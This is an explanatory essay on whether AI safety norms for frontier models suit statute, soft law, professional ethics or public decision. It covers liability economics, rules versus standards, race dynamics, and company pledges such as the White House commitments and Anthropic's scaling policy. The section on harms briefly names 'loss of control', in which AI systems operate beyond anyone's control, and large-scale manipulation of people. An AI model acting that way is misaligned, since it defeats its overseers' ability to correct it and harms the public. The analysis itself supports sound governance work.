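# When AI Safety Norms Should Be Law, Professional Ethics or Political Settlement

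## What law, professional ethics and political settlement are

AI safety norms are statements of what the developers of artificial intelligence (AI), or their staff, must or must not do to keep AI from causing serious harm. Legislatures in Europe and the United States have written some of them into statutes. Companies have promised others to governments or published them as company policy. Engineers hold some as a matter of conscience, written down or not. A few concern questions so contested that only a public decision could settle them. A statute, a professional duty and a vote serve different purposes, and a norm that badly needs one of them may benefit little from another, so turning a pledge into a statute does not always improve the norm.

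### Frontier AI and the harms in question

Most of the norms in dispute concern frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a medical question, unlike a model that only plays chess. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses "frontier AI" loosely for particularly capable general-purpose AI. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), which sixteen companies initially made, count a model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day.

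A comparative test never goes out of date, but companies cannot easily tell from it whether a rule applies to them, so legislators have used numerical thresholds. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a state law, a frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general statute on AI, uses a presumptive threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. Such thresholds go out of date quickly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies may follow to show they comply with the Act. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that the Act's strictest duties would reach some 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

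Bengio and colleagues sort the harms from AI into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated answers to "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's capacity to make their own choices. The AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that can arise from the most capable general-purpose models, and this is the meaning that matters for safety norms. The Code's drafters named four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

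California's legislators chose a narrower scope. They defined "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes ten thousand small frauds, however large the total loss, and a slow loss of jobs.

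### Norms and advice

Much writing about AI safety offers advice, which recommends things without requiring them of anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do, which social pressure usually keeps in place. People who adopt a norm use it to guide their own conduct and to judge other people's. Advice lacks that second use because nobody has a complaint against someone who ignores it, even if ignoring it is foolish.

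The English philosopher Hobbes argued in *Leviathan*, his 1651 treatise on government, that counsel is meant to benefit the person who receives it, and that nobody can be obliged to follow it "because the hurt of not following it is his own". A consultant who tells a company to back up its files is giving counsel. A rule against releasing a model that helps strangers make a pathogen is different, because the people who would be hurt are not the ones who decide. Hobbes also thought a command always serves the commander's own benefit, which fits modern law less well, but his point about who bears the hurt still holds. He was also right that a person who covenants to follow advice turns it into something like a command. A company does this when it publicly promises to test its models, even if no court ever hears a case about the promise.

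A statute can include both norms and statements that are not norms. California's legislators set a norm when they required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. A few lines later, they wrote that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving less powerful models.

### The four instruments

Hard law consists of rules that a court or public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a statute in which the US Congress caps emissions of a pollutant. The cap binds the people it covers (obligation), leaves little doubt about what they must do (precision), and gives courts and agencies authority to interpret and apply it (delegation). These properties can vary independently. The Sherman Act, the main American statute against monopolies, is imprecise, but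 it works as hard law because courts have the authority to fill in its meaning. Abbott and colleagues regard this combination of imprecision and delegation as a common and effective answer to uncertainty. Legislators who cannot yet specify a good AI safety test can therefore still legislate, provided somebody competent has the power to interpret what they wrote.

Abbott and colleagues left coercive enforcement out of their definition because they were writing about relations between states, where a coercive sovereign is rare. For companies within a government's reach, the definition should include it. Abbott and colleagues also insist that form and content are separate. A declaration that binds nobody, for example, can have exactly the same content as a statute.

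Soft law consists of written expectations, such as pledges, guidelines and codes, that no public authority can enforce directly. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* gives the example of the LEED standards for green buildings, which the US Green Building Council, a private body, introduced in 1993. A builder who ignores them breaks no law but does not get the certificate. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, identifies enforcement as soft law's weakness, since compliance depends on reputation, public scrutiny and a company's internal governance, and strong commercial pressure can outweigh all of these. He also shows that soft law can later shape binding law. Ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019 reappear in the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability.

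The word "directly" in the definition matters because soft law can be backed by hard law. No company has to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which is soft law, but signing is one way to comply with a statute that carries fines. Calling the Code simply "voluntary" understates the pressure behind it.

Professional ethics means the duties that members of an occupation owe to the public and that the occupation itself teaches and enforces. For example, doctors must keep their patients' secrets. Medical schools teach this duty, colleagues expect it, and a disciplinary panel can act on a breach. Professional guidelines count as soft law under the legal scholar Gary Marchant's definition, which Brookings adopts, but professional ethics is distinctive because members internalise its norms. A doctor asked at dinner about a neighbour's illness changes the subject without looking up the rule. Research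 reviewed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may need self-control to break a norm they have internalised, such as the one against breaking promises, though the details remain unclear. This research concerns norms in general, so it makes it plausible that professionals internalise their duties but doesn't show how well any particular profession's training achieves this.

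A political settlement is a decision on a contested question that people accept because a public procedure, such as an inquiry followed by a vote, produced it. Suppose a town has argued for years about a bypass. Engineers can estimate how much time drivers would save, and ecologists can describe what would happen to the meadow in its path, but neither can tell the town whether the time saved is worth losing the meadow. An inquiry hears both sides, the council votes, and the losers accept the result while still thinking it wrong. Hobbes called the sense of an assembly "the resolution of the debate and end of all deliberation". He had little faith in assemblies for weighing advice, because eloquence sways people, and he recommended hearing advisers one at a time, which is roughly what an inquiry does before the vote. The settlement lasts as long as people accept the procedure, so a rigged inquiry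 would not produce one.

### Enforcing, carrying and deciding

Political settlement is a way to decide on a norm, law is a way to enforce it, and professional ethics is a way for professionals to uphold it through their own judgement. The same norm can therefore be all three, as when a vote produces a statute that professionals then adopt as their own standard.

California has turned an industry safety norm into law. By 2025 the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, which set out how they test for catastrophic risk and what they will do about the results. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. An expert working group then set out policy principles, legislators held hearings, and a narrower bill, SB 53, became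 law. In the bill's opening findings, legislators acknowledged that frameworks were already industry best practice but found some developers' reporting too patchy to protect the public. They therefore voted to make it mandatory, with civil penalties for violations. Engineers and their colleagues will still decide for themselves whether honest risk reporting is part of doing their job properly.

A state can also have an enforceable AI law before the country has agreed on who should make such laws. On 11 December 2025, less than three months after California's governor signed SB 53, a US executive order sought to limit the states' authority to regulate AI. In Pasqua's view, the order may put the federal government and the states on a collision course.

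### Five questions to ask of any norm

How a norm works in practice depends on who writes it, whom it binds, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and who may change it. The everyday examples above compare as follows.

| | Cap on a pollutant | Green-building standard | Medical confidentiality | Vote on a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Congress | A private council | The medical profession | The town council, after an inquiry |
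| Whom it binds | The emitters it covers | Builders who want the certificate | Doctors | The whole town |
| Who checks | Agencies and courts | The certifier | Colleagues and disciplinary panels | Voters, the press, objectors |
| What follows a breach | A fine or an order | No certificate | A reprimand, or the end of a career | A court challenge, or lost seats at the next election |
| Who may change it | Congress | The private council | The profession | A later vote |

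Norms also differ in who can change them. Abbott and colleagues take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart a distinction between primary rules, which tell people what to do, and secondary rules, which give someone the power to make, alter and apply the primary ones. Two norms can share a primary rule but have different secondary rules. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments noted that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised to explain any changes publicly, so each company can change how it meets its commitments. A large developer in California may also rewrite its safety framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, and only the legislature can remove its duty to have a framework.

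### Four sample norms

Four norms will serve as test cases, because they put very different demands on the instruments.

*Test a model for dangerous capabilities before release.* The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and companies that sign the EU's Code commit to a full risk assessment before putting one on the market. Checking is the hard part, because a developer that runs its own tests also decides how thorough they are. The Code therefore also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

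California law requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An official can check whether a developer met the deadline without knowing much about AI, but first has to find out that an incident happened.

The norm that employees should speak up when their employer hides a hazard binds individuals, often against the wishes of the company that pays them. SB 53 extends protections for whistleblowers, according to Goodwin. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the EU to open a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers because they found existing legal protection too limited. Legal protection makes speaking up less risky, but employees still have to be willing to do it.

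*Do not build a system whose risk society has not accepted.* The Seoul signatories came close to this when they committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. But the companies define those thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". Signatories of the European Commission's Code likewise write their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. Under both texts, a developer should not proceed if it judges the risk too great. The sample norm relies on society's judgement instead, and neither text sets up a procedure for the public to accept or refuse the risk.

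### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

AI companies gave the White House voluntary safety pledges in 2023, and governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The Seoul commitments followed on 21 May 2024, and the Paris summit took place in February 2025. The EU AI Act began to enter into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine those providers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026; Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025,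 and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

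## How to decide which instrument fits a norm

At Seoul in 2024, AI companies pledged to assess their models' risks before release. A little over a year later, EU law required something similar. Whether the legal duty was an improvement depends on what was wrong with the pledge. Economists and legal scholars have compared such instruments for decades, mostly for factories, drivers and polluters, and much of their work also applies to AI companies.

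### Paying for harm or preventing it

A government can control a dangerous activity through liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it, or through regulation, which requires precautions in advance. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that should decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

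Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had already worked out much of the argument mathematically. The more a company spends on care, x, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. Society does best if the company minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If the company fears only lawsuits, victims sue with probability q, and its assets are y, it instead minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), because it cannot pay out more than it owns.

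Suppose a developer has $10 billion, its model could do $100 billion of damage, and there is an even chance that victims could trace the damage to the company and sue. If the accident happens, the developer expects to pay $5 billion on average. It will therefore take only as much care as it would to prevent a $5 billion accident, although the actual damage would be twenty times larger.

Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model, which is that the regulator knows only the average danger that companies pose. It therefore sets a single standard, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Regulation is still better than liability if companies' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, or if the companies pose similar levels of danger. Often the best policy uses both. The regulator sets a somewhat lower standard than it otherwise would,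 and liability leads the more dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires. But if the threat of a lawsuit is very weak, adding liability to regulation has no benefit.

For frontier AI, the four considerations favour different instruments. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Their limited ability to pay and the difficulty of suing them favour regulation, at least for the largest harms, including human extinction, after which nobody could sue. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for treating frontier development like blasting with dynamite, but concedes that damages for a million deaths would bankrupt any developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

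Liability could also make developers less careful. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that a company which looks for dangers in its own models may produce evidence for future plaintiffs, so the prospect of lawsuits discourages it from looking. This matters more for AI than for most products because society relies on developers to discover the risks. A developer facing a ruinous claim also has little to lose, so it may race faster in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law, which makes people pay when they fail to take reasonable care, suits AI better than other forms of liability, so it is significant that he still considers it urgent to regulate before harm occurs.

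Officials can also have information about a risk that companies lack. When Shavell extended his model to include this possibility, regulation could correct companies that underestimated the risk. Biological weapons may be such a case, since some of the relevant knowledge is secret.

### How much to spell out

A legislature that has decided to regulate must still choose how much detail to write into the law. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, whereas a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards, when judging what somebody did. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is a rule, and a duty to take "reasonable care" in testing would be a standard. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use because each company has to guess what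 they require and each judge has to work it out again.

Suppose a detailed testing rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a general standard costs 20 to write and 5 per use. The two break even at 20 uses. For 15 models the standard is cheaper, at 95 against 115. For 300 models the rule is cheaper, at 400 against 1,520. But if testing methods change so quickly that legislators must rewrite the rule every year, they pay the 100 each time. With few frontier developers and unsettled methods, a standard is probably the better choice for testing for now. Reporting deadlines don't have this problem because they don't depend on testing methods.

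A regulator can prescribe a technology if firms are much alike, or set a target if it can measure what they produce. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) saw most promise in making firms plan. Each firm identifies its own hazards, writes down how it will control them and keeps records for inspectors. American food-safety regulators have used this method.

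Frontier AI seems to fit the description, because nobody can count the catastrophes a developer has prevented. A safety framework is a plan of this kind. But frontier AI differs from food in one way, as *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out. Letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable causes little trouble in food safety, where everyone understands the risks, but a great deal when the technology is new and could affect almost every part of the economy.

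Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) considers when states should want agreements with more obligation, precision and delegation, the three properties of legalisation described earlier. These harder agreements make promises more credible, which matters most when the temptation to cheat is strong. They also take longer to negotiate and restrict states more, so states that cannot foresee the consequences may prefer to soften one of the three properties. For AI testing, precision looks like the one to soften, as in the Sherman Act. The Seoul commitments instead leave out obligation and delegation, which is a poor choice if the companies face strong pressure to cheat.

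Regulators also have to decide how severely to respond when a company breaks a rule. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, arranges the options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and the suspension or loss of a licence at the top. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company will not cooperate and comes back down when it does. Most cases end near the base, but only because companies know about the harsher penalties above. American frontier developers need no licence to release a model, so regulators cannot threaten to revoke one. The book also proposes enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and the state punishes it for breaking them.

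### A race between two companies

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, are each deciding whether to adopt a safeguard that would slow their releases. The numbers measure how well each company does.

| | Birch adopts | Birch does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Alder adopts | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 2, Birch 12 |
| Alder does not adopt | Alder 12, Birch 2 | Alder 5, Birch 5 |

If Birch adopts the safeguard, Alder gets 10 by adopting it too and 12 by going without. If Birch goes without, Alder gets 2 by adopting and 5 by going without. Alder therefore does better without the safeguard whatever Birch does. Birch is in the same position, so neither adopts it and each gets 5, although each would get 10 if both adopted it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists a "perverse race dynamic" of this sort among the main reasons frontier developers underinvest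 in safety.

If both companies sign a pledge to adopt the safeguard but breaking it carries no penalty, the numbers in the table and the result stay the same. Sincerity doesn't help much, because a sincere company that keeps its word when the other doesn't ends up with 2. A company can also withdraw its pledge, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Pledges have some force when customers leave or staff resign over a broken one, but those losses are penalties, and they must be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the pledge.

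Alder gains 2 by going without the safeguard if Birch adopts it, and 3 if Birch does not. An expected penalty above 3 outweighs both gains, so adopting becomes each company's best choice whatever the other does. If the penalty is between 2 and 3, each company will adopt the safeguard only if it expects the other to. A pledge that fails on its own can work alongside a penalty of this size, because it gives each company some reason to expect the other to adopt.

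The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must exceed 12 for the expected penalty to exceed 3. That is more than either company earns in any outcome of the game. Shavell's point about assets applies again here, because a company with assets of only 5 cannot pay such a fine. To deter that company, inspectors would need a better than three-in-five chance of catching it, even if the fine took everything it had. Better inspection lowers the fine needed. If inspectors catch three breaches in four, any fine above 4 is enough.

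Real fines can be small by this measure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million and, unlike the bill the governor vetoed in 2024, does not focus on making companies liable for harm. The maximum penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue above $500 million. A fine of that size will deter a breach only if the developer gains very little from the breach or fears the publicity more than the fine.

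This analysis assumes that everyone agrees on how much weight the risk deserves, and therefore on the numbers in the table. A sceptic might think that the safeguard mostly delays useful products. She would change the result to 4 each if both companies adopt it, and to 6 for a company that goes without it while its rival adopts it, and keep the other figures. The same expected penalty, anything above 3, would still make both companies adopt the safeguard, but each company's result would fall from 5 to 4.

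Those figures would also describe a safeguard that costs the two companies a little and saves the lives of thousands of strangers, who do not appear in the table. The fine would then be well worth imposing, and the companies would have no reason to make a pledge, since they do better without the safeguard. Game theory can show how to make companies comply, but somebody still has to decide how much the strangers' risk should count.

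### Whether technology outruns the law

A common objection to AI statutes is that they arrive too late, which scholars call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant argued for soft law on this ground in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Fifteen years earlier, he had been in discussions where some people insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, and in 2021 the United States still had no statute specific to it. Soft law is also easier to try out and to drop when it fails, and it can apply across borders.

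Marchant's evidence on how well soft law works is less encouraging. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft law programmes for AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. The more effective programmes were seen as legitimate and had some credible indirect enforcement. For example, leading journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists can show that they followed agreed standards. Courts can also treat an industry's established principles as the measure of proper care, and insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore them.

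Marchant conceded that guidelines are harder to sustain when following them hurts profits. Stem cell researchers need journals to publish their work, but a frontier developer doesn't need approval from any comparable gatekeeper to reach its customers. The argument from speed is therefore weakest for the norms that reduce profits most, and many important safety norms do reduce profits.

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen make a more limited claim about international governance in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*. They want five things, including tools for certifying AI systems and a global observatory to study risks, and think that only one, a body with some enforcement powers, requires a treaty. Governments could start on the others immediately. They say that a treaty would be preferable and that soft law can prepare the way for one, as the non-binding Universal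 Declaration of Human Rights did. This is a good reason to begin with soft law while hard law is unavailable, but it doesn't justify delay by a legislature that is ready to act.

Since 2021, legislatures in the EU, California and elsewhere have legislated on AI, so it is harder to argue that they cannot do so in time to matter. The more serious worry is that their statutes may go out of date.

One option is to put lasting duties in the statute and details that may change elsewhere. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest in *From Principles to Rules* that policymakers should mostly start with binding principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers applied them, while the state urgently built up its own expertise. As knowledge improved, regulators could replace some principles with specific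 rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a named method. Kaplow's analysis also supports this approach, since a detailed rule becomes worth its cost once the method stops changing and more companies have to follow the rule.

This advice depends heavily on two of the assumptions that Schuett and colleagues list. The first is that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, and the second is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The second is plausible, since a building inspector can notice a missing fire door without being able to design the building. If it is false for AI, developers with the wrong incentives would in effect decide what "safe and secure" means. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be preferable if their assumptions do not hold.

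### Measures that stop tracking the risk

Specific rules usually depend on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what legislators care about. A speed limit is a proxy for safe driving. In AI law, the amount of computing used to train a model is a proxy for how dangerous it might be. Proxies in technology law tend to stop working, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* collects several examples.

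The closest example is the American restrictions on exporting supercomputers, which the government defined by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1991 the threshold was 195. As foreign manufacturers began selling faster machines, the government raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000. By then the threshold hardly mattered, because since the late 1990s buyers had been able to link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government still used the measure until 2006.

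A law can also fail because its drafters wrongly predict which technology people will use. In 1992, Congress expected digital audio tape to become popular and wrote detailed rules for home recording on it, but excluded copies stored on computer hard drives. The law therefore didn't cover an early MP3 player that copied music from hard drives, and it was obsolete within six years.

Even if legislators set a computing threshold for AI well, it can soon cover many models that pose little danger and miss some that pose a lot. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold, and as training methods improve, developers can build capable models that stay below it. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic image classifier to a fixed level of accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

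Legislators can slow this down by stating the threshold's purpose in the law, so that courts and officials don't treat the number as an end in itself, and by letting an agency change it quickly. For example, after the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just outside the limits. A year later the department issued a new rule that covered the redesigned chips, and waived the usual 30-day wait before it took effect. An agency needs both the power and the will to act this quickly, and it could use the same power to weaken the rule.

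### Registration and licensed private regulators

A wrong threshold also matters less when crossing it has minor consequences. In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national registry for the most advanced models. They set the threshold just above the largest model then available because officials could not see what lay beyond it, and did not claim that danger began there. A developer would tell the government in confidence how much computing and data it had used, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. It would not have to meet any safety standard, so the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would only have to do some paperwork.

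Registration would still give the state a powerful sanction. Hadfield would penalise commercial customers who used an unregistered model, much as employers face penalties for failing to check that a new employee may legally work. Many customers would therefore help enforce registration by checking the models they use. If officials suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model, which would supply the missing sanction at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

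Hadfield's more ambitious proposal, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a regulatory market. The government would define an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license competing private regulators to turn that outcome into tests and requirements. Every developer would have to hire one of them and stay in good standing with it. A regulator whose methods failed to achieve the outcome could lose its licence.

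The scheme is meant to solve two problems. The first is that governments lack the technical knowledge to write the tests, and private money could pay for people to invent them. The second is that companies and industry bodies now decide how much risk is acceptable, and Hadfield would return that decision to government. She compares her private regulators to FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. FINRA has no competitors, but Hadfield wants several regulators so that the government could close one without leaving the industry unregulated, which would make the threat of closure credible.

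The danger of regulatory markets is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator which fails to meet the government's outcomes will lose its licence and all its customers, and she thinks capture by industry is probably no more likely than with public regulators. That reply is convincing for self-driving cars, where officials can count accidents, but much less so for biological weapons, because a lenient regulator and a strict one will have the same record until an attack happens. Hadfield emphasises that there is no established science for measuring such risks. She also acknowledges that competition needs sufficient scale, which a handful of frontier developers may not provide. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for common, measurable harms than for catastrophes.

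### Six tests

These theories and objections suggest six questions to ask about any proposed safety norm.

1. How much harm could fall on outsiders? If the people at risk are mostly strangers to the company, and the harm could exceed what the company is able to pay, the case for enforceable duties in advance is strong. If the company or its customers bear most of the loss, liability, contracts and advice may be enough.

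2. Can anyone observe whether people comply? Law works best on conduct that an inspector can see, such as a missed deadline or an unpublished document. Poor observability raises the fine needed for deterrence, perhaps beyond what any company could pay. Legislators can respond by requiring plans and records, or by protecting insiders who report what they have seen.

3. How much does a company lose by complying when its rivals do not? A pledge may be enough if it loses nothing, as with a shared format for incident reports. The more it loses, the larger the penalty has to be, and a pledge without one is likely to fail.

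4. How quickly does the right behaviour change? Fast change is a reason to keep technical detail out of statutes and put it in codes or guidance that someone can revise. It is a weak reason to leave out the duty itself, since an obligation to test for serious dangers can outlast many testing methods.

5. Does the norm depend on individual judgement? No legislature can list in advance every odd result that an engineer ought to report. Where the right action depends on noticing something and caring about it, professional ethics has to do much of the work, and law can help mainly by protecting people who act on their judgement.

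6. Do people disagree about values, or only about facts? More testing can reduce a disagreement about how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen. It cannot settle how large a chance of catastrophe is worth accepting in return for new medicines. When a norm depends on a question like that, the public decision should come before the choice of penalties, because a fine only makes companies follow whatever answer somebody has already given.

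## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

AI companies have made public safety pledges to governments since 2023, and enough time has passed to check whether the companies kept them. Signing a pledge is easy, but the company then has to interpret it, carry it out and tell the public what it did. Companies have mostly done this without outside supervision.

### How a pledge works

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments that the White House had sought. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presents the commitments as immediate steps while officials worked on regulation.

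The companies promised to red-team their own models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The companies further agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

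The three-page text leaves a lot open. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without defining what that involves. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it didn't apply to a new model that only equalled OpenAI's GPT-4. For the September signatories, officials changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments, and that only one of the eight concerns public reporting. Most of the soft law programmes in Gutierrez and Marchant's survey had the same gap.

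The Seoul commitments of 2024 gave outsiders more to check. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, including its risk thresholds, before the Paris summit of February 2025. It also promised to be open about how it applied the framework, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Twelve developers have since published frameworks. Outsiders can now compare each developer's conduct with its framework, though the developer wrote the framework itself.

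The newest American pledge goes a little further on paper. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Outside evaluators would be an improvement on the 2023 commitments if companies gave them enough access. Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

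### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues assessed what companies had done about the 2023 commitments using 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. These included whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it reported its models' limitations. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. A company earned a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024; leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count.

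Using a detailed rubric, the two scorers agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, which also gives companies plenty of room to choose the easier interpretation.

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places with an average of 74 per cent, and no other company scored above 53. Companies that signed in July 2023 did better than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, since both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something.

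Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, at 92 per cent, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84 per cent.

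A company with a low score on this scale may still have kept its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and security teams have good reason not to describe their defences. Some companies that scored zero for weight security may therefore protect their weights well. Secrecy probably does not explain every zero, because for each of the three security indicators at least one company found something it could safely publish.

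A point does not prove good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also cannot show that the pledge changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, which it would want to advertise anyway. The 52 per cent measures how much of the pledge the public could verify, and about half is a poor result for commitments meant to earn public trust.

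### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, Anthropic made if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined.

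A footnote contained an exception. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, in which case it would also press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that all of the commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

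The policy affected what Anthropic built. To meet level 3, the company developed classifiers, smaller programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. The same month, it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security had to withstand, and described the change as a minor revision.

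Anthropic had also revised the policy after falling short of it. In a review of the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and in others had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. The change may well have been sensible, but Anthropic itself decided both how serious its lapses were and what the new deadline would be.

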